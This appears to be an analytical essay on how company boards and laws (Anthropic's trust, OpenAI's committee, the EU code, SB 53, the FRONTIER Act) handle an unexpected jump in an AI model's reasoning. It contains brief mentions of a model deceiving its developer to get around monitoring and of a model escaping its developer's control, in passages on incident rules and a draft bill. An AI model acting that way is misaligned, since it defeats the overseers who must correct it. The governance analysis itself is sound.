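At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees hold no stock in the company (Anthropic, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

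Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force or prevent a delay. This protects a cautious board from investors who want faster releases. But if the founders and the trust agreed to take a reckless risk, other shareholders could not outvote them.

The trust cannot stop a release directly, but it can replace the directors who allowed it. Its board majority was incomplete in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one vacant seat that belonged to the trust. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the six directors had split evenly over delaying a release.

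Opinions differ on how much power the trust has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it if employees vote with them, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and a physicist. They would probably need help to interpret a 14-point gain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that such an arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

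Outsiders would find it hard to make the trust do its job. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Even if half of Anthropic's shares did not count toward the total, meeting the 10% threshold would still require shares worth about $75 billion at the expected valuation. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

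### When Anthropic's board must approve

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, normally approve a Risk Report. The board and the trust must both approve it only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models.

A large jump can make that approval less likely to be needed. If Anthropic catches up with a rival, it may well cite the rival's model to justify going ahead, and then the directors and trustees must approve. If it jumps far ahead of everyone, there is no comparable model to cite, so management must argue that the risk is acceptable in itself, and it can approve that argument without the board. The rule is a sensible check on using a rival's model as an excuse, but it requires the least from directors when a model is furthest from anything people have experience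 with.

A separate commitment by Anthropic covers part of this gap. If the company has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so it will rarely have such evidence.

Risk Reports do not appear with each model, so a launch in three weeks may fall between two of them. The trust could ask for an outside review, but the policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment, and by then the model would have been on sale for more than a week.

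In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose that Anthropic's board sign off before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable. The same rule could cover any model that exceeds its forecast by a set margin.

Sharma adds that authority is not enough without money to pay for a delay. He would have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. By the figures in Mowshowitz's review, Anthropic could afford one. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion and it had $131 billion on hand, so losing a whole quarter's revenue would use up about 13% of its cash. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, nearly 12 years of revenue at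 that rate. The company can easily survive one delay, but its directors know it depends on fast growth.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest |
| What directors weigh on safety issues | Only the mission | Profit, the people affected and the public purpose |
| Who usually decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
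| Separate body with power to halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | None named in its safety framework |
| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general, and shareholders | Shareholders |

On paper, OpenAI's directors are better placed than Anthropic's to act on a sudden gain in reasoning, because they have a committee that can stop a release without proof of a specific danger, and they must leave profit out of the decision. Anthropic relies more on its managers' willingness to be careful. Both boards have a safety committee, which would help them under the first limb of the oversight duty. According to KSL, the members of Anthropic's committee in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

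### Whether warnings reach the directors

Directors can use these powers only if someone tells them about safety concerns. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether staff feel free to do so. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

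The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what instructions they had been given. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company that fears the theft of its models has good reason to enforce confidentiality rules, and researchers have good reason to speak frankly to the evaluators they work with. Whoever is right, another employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about communication may decide not to report a strange result that breaks no rule.

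Suppose a surprising score has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The board then learns of it 41% of the time. If staff can also report directly to the board, and do so half of the time whatever their managers do, that rises to 70%. If fear makes them half as likely to report directly, it falls to 56%. The loss could be greater, because the same fear may also make the four people less likely to pass the score on.

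Anthropic's policy gives staff a fairly strong channel to the board. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary and must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. At least 200 employees also see the full Risk Reports, so management would find it hard to give the directors a misleading version without anyone noticing. But the reporting process is for breaches of the policy, and a 14-point gain is not a breach, so an employee who worries about one may have nothing to report.

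### Risk committees and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have long had this problem, and some researchers want AI companies to copy their solutions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 51 experts about 50 practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. On average, they agreed with all 50, including a board risk committee and an internal audit team. The sample was small and the survey did not cover what each practice would cost, so the results are better evidence that experts broadly approve of the practices than of which ones companies should adopt first.

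An internal audit team checks whether the company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that such a team would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and could also be a contact for whistleblowers. In the OpenAI dispute, a team like this could have given the directors an account of the dismissals independent of the managers who carried them out.

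For jumps, the team could run a simple check once a year. It could choose ten models, including some the company never released, and compare each model's forecast with its result. For every large miss, it could look up when staff knew, when the directors heard, and who was using the model in the meantime. If the directors had heard about only two of five large misses, the board would know that its reporting system did not work, and under the second limb it could not safely ignore that finding.

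Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money, slows work down, has little empirical evidence behind it and depends heavily on the people who do it. AI companies would have particular trouble hiring auditors who understand the models well enough to challenge the researchers. Anthropic already pays an outside party to check about once a year whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. But that review does not cover whether the company's judgments about risk were sound. It also would not reveal that staff had failed to report a jump in reasoning, because no procedure requires them to report one.

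## What statutes and codes require when a model improves

Company law gives directors no legal reason to respond to a sudden gain in a model's abilities. A statute could give them one by requiring a review whenever a model far exceeds its forecast, but no statute in force does this. European rules come closest, because a code of practice there treats a material change in a model's abilities as grounds for a new assessment, whether or not anyone expected the change. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them, so each developer decides what it must do after a sudden gain.

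| Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
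| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal that the company circulated to lawmakers |
| SAFE AI Act | Published outline of a future bill |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's drafters wrote that they expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

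A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the condition. For the leading developers, a sudden gain in ability doesn't trigger this duty, because they know their computing budget before training starts. But if a small company's model matched the best models with less computing power, the company would have to notify the Commission because of the model's ability alone, whether or not it had forecast that ability.

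Under the Act, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by following the code of practice. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the resulting "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

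The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and distinguishes light evaluations from a full risk assessment. Each company chooses when to run light evaluations, using trigger points such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out the full assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, every company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

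The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. METR (2025) gave these timelines their own heading in its template for signatories. If a model reached a tier a year early, the estimate would be wrong. The code doesn't require a company to reassess its whole safety framework just because an estimate was wrong, but it gives a material change in a model's capabilities as one example of a reason to do so.

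After release, a company must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, which cover many of the gains that arrive after training. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing has changed, it will release a better model in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

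A "similarly safe or safer" model also needs no outside evaluators. To count as similarly safe or safer for a given risk, it must score no higher than an accepted reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no other difference that would increase that risk. Companies usually have enough information for this comparison only about their own models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

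A general jump in capability would normally rule out this exemption. If the reference model scores 70% on a hacking benchmark and the new one scores 84%, the new model needs outside evaluation, even if its makers predicted that score. But a model that improved only at mathematics might still be exempt from outside evaluation for biological risk. Companies can also skip outside evaluation if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, which is more likely when a model has just become too capable for the usual tests.

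The code requires more than testing. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, based on tiers they set themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the code for making companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. Supporters of capability thresholds make the same argument.

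A company doesn't need EU approval before it releases a model. It sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the day of release. Sometimes it can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Commission can then demand information, restrict the model or order a recall. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

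### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statute, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

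For sudden gains, the most important part of SB 53 is the requirement that companies comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to conduct a review after any gain far above forecast, California could fine it for skipping the review. A company that made no promise about sudden gains would not have that obligation. Companies can also keep their stricter promises out of the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a rule about sudden gains in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically become enforceable.

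In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and a large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Suppose a company retrains a model already on sale, and the model gains 14 points on a capability index with no new features. Under the European code, that gain is a material change in capabilities, and the company must assess the model before releasing the new version. In California, whether the company must publish a new report depends on its own definition of a substantial modification.

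A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law defines such a risk narrowly. Counsel Stack gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An unexplained jump in reasoning doesn't meet that definition, because nobody has yet foreseen any particular harm from it.

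The law also requires large developers to give the staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to report anything that substantially endangers the public, and to share the reports with directors every quarter. But this requirement, like Anthropic's reporting process, does little for an employee who has only seen a surprising score.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The 2026 amendment removed the prohibition and rewrote most of the act to follow California's approach. It also requires a disclosure statement from large developers and gives the state power to make rules. Officials could use that power to ask for more information about sudden gains,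 so it could eventually matter more than the current text.

| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models as capable as the most advanced, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| Main triggers | Company's own trigger points, release, material change in capabilities | Release, substantial modification, internal-use schedule | Much the same as California |
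| Deadline for the report on a model | By release, with a short extension in some cases | By release | By release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
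| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None specific to dangerous models | None specific to dangerous models |

The penalties differ more than the duties. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes' income. A European fine of 3% of a year's turnover at that rate would be about $2 billion. In the earlier example of a review that costs $300 million, a company that considered only the fine would rather pay California than delay, but would think much harder about Europe. (A company can commit several violations, and bad publicity may cost it more than either state's fine.)

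### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large American company has signed the European code and sells its models in Europe, California and New York. It starts training a model on 4 January 2027. On 15 February, staff find that the model has gained 14 points instead of the 5 they forecast. They begin using it throughout the company on 1 March, and the company releases it on 3 May.

| Stage | Europe | California and New York |
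|---|---|---|
| Training starts, 4 January | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | No new filing |
| Jump, 15 February | Deepen the assessment if light evaluations call for it | Nothing, unless the company's own framework has a rule |
| Internal use, from 1 March | Continue assessing, and proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Follow the framework's process for extensive internal use, and send any risk assessment on the regular schedule |
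| Release, 3 May | Finish the full assessment and send the report to the AI Office | Publish the transparency report |

Europe's rules apply first, but because of the model's computing power rather than the jump in its reasoning. The jump matters only if one of the company's trigger points falls soon after it. If the company evaluates at the end of each month and the jump comes two weeks before that, the code requires nothing new of staff in the meantime, even though they already know about the jump.

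California and New York law first affects the model on 1 March, through whatever the company's framework requires before extensive internal use. The regular summary could easily come too late. If summaries are due every three months and the model spends two months in internal use, there is a one-in-three chance that none is due before release. Even a summary that arrives in time covers only assessments the company has made.

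The states' incident rules might not apply either. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can also count if a model uses it against its developer to get around monitoring, and if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might go unreported unless it met that second test.

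None of the three regimes requires the company to wait because of the jump in reasoning. The European rules come closest, but they let the company decide whether the risk is acceptable. Even they might not apply if the company kept the model for its own use, because the Act is aimed at companies that put models on the market and largely exempts research before that. This gap will matter more if developers keep their strongest models internal, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed.

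### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

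Nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary accord. A Newsweek commentary listed by Newsroom America (2026) questioned the phrase "morally binding" and argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. That seems right when a company has decided to take a risk. The accord could still help shareholders in an oversight suit if a company promised board oversight and didn't provide it.

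The federal government can sometimes stop a model without a dedicated AI safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic blocked them for everyone. A Cato Institute commentary criticized the administration for using export controls to force the shutdown without any public explanation. The episode suggests that officials can act quickly, but if they can do so without giving reasons, developers have little guidance on what to review.

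### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would cover the same size of model as California does but impose several levels of duty. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess them at least every six months.

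Of the American proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a rule for sudden gains in capability. If the verifier decides, because of "emergent model capabilities" or other new information, that its earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate.

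If these rules applied to the model in the example and the verifier reached its decision on 17 February, two days after the jump, its report would be due by 24 February. The verifier's opinion on the company's response would follow by 10 March, nine days after internal use began and almost eight weeks before release. An outsider would therefore have reviewed the jump while the company could still change its plans. But the relevant clause of the bill only requires the developer to give the verifier information on request, so the developer could wait to be asked about a surprising score.

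The bill also requires the government to revoke a verifier's license if technology makes its testing methods obsolete. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature. Read literally, this definition could exclude a retrained model that reasons much better but does the same job, although officials would have to write more detailed criteria.

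Those officials would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and review them each year, so they could require written forecasts and a review after a large miss without a new act of Congress. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the responsible office would have many duties, with the rules due within 180 days. Companies would also have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days, the hiring deadline would probably not fall before summer 2028.

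The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes proposed legislation that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day.

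A sudden gain in reasoning would not be enough for such an order, because the Secretary must describe the circumstances that might lead to a catastrophe. The power is therefore most useful after a review has found evidence of danger. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not require such evidence.

### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack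 or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026) collected the main objections to the draft bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators would need no license, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

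The last objection is the most serious for sudden gains. The draft would override state laws on transparency, evaluation and incident reporting, so if experience showed that sudden gains predict danger, only Congress could add a rule about them. The court procedure is easier to defend. The order in June gave Anthropic good reason to fear that the government could switch off its models without explanation. But the FRONTIER Act also limits that risk by requiring written reasons, short orders and a hearing. It also lets the government act before the hearing instead of after a trial.

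Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has since called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

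A House bill unveiled a few days after the Hugging Face attack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create a targeted emergency power.

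The proposals disagree about whether states could set their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that Illinois's legislature had gone further than the other two states by requiring independent audits. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but no legislature has yet tried a law that requires safety review after a sudden jump in capability, and a state could test one sooner than Congress if federal law allowed it.
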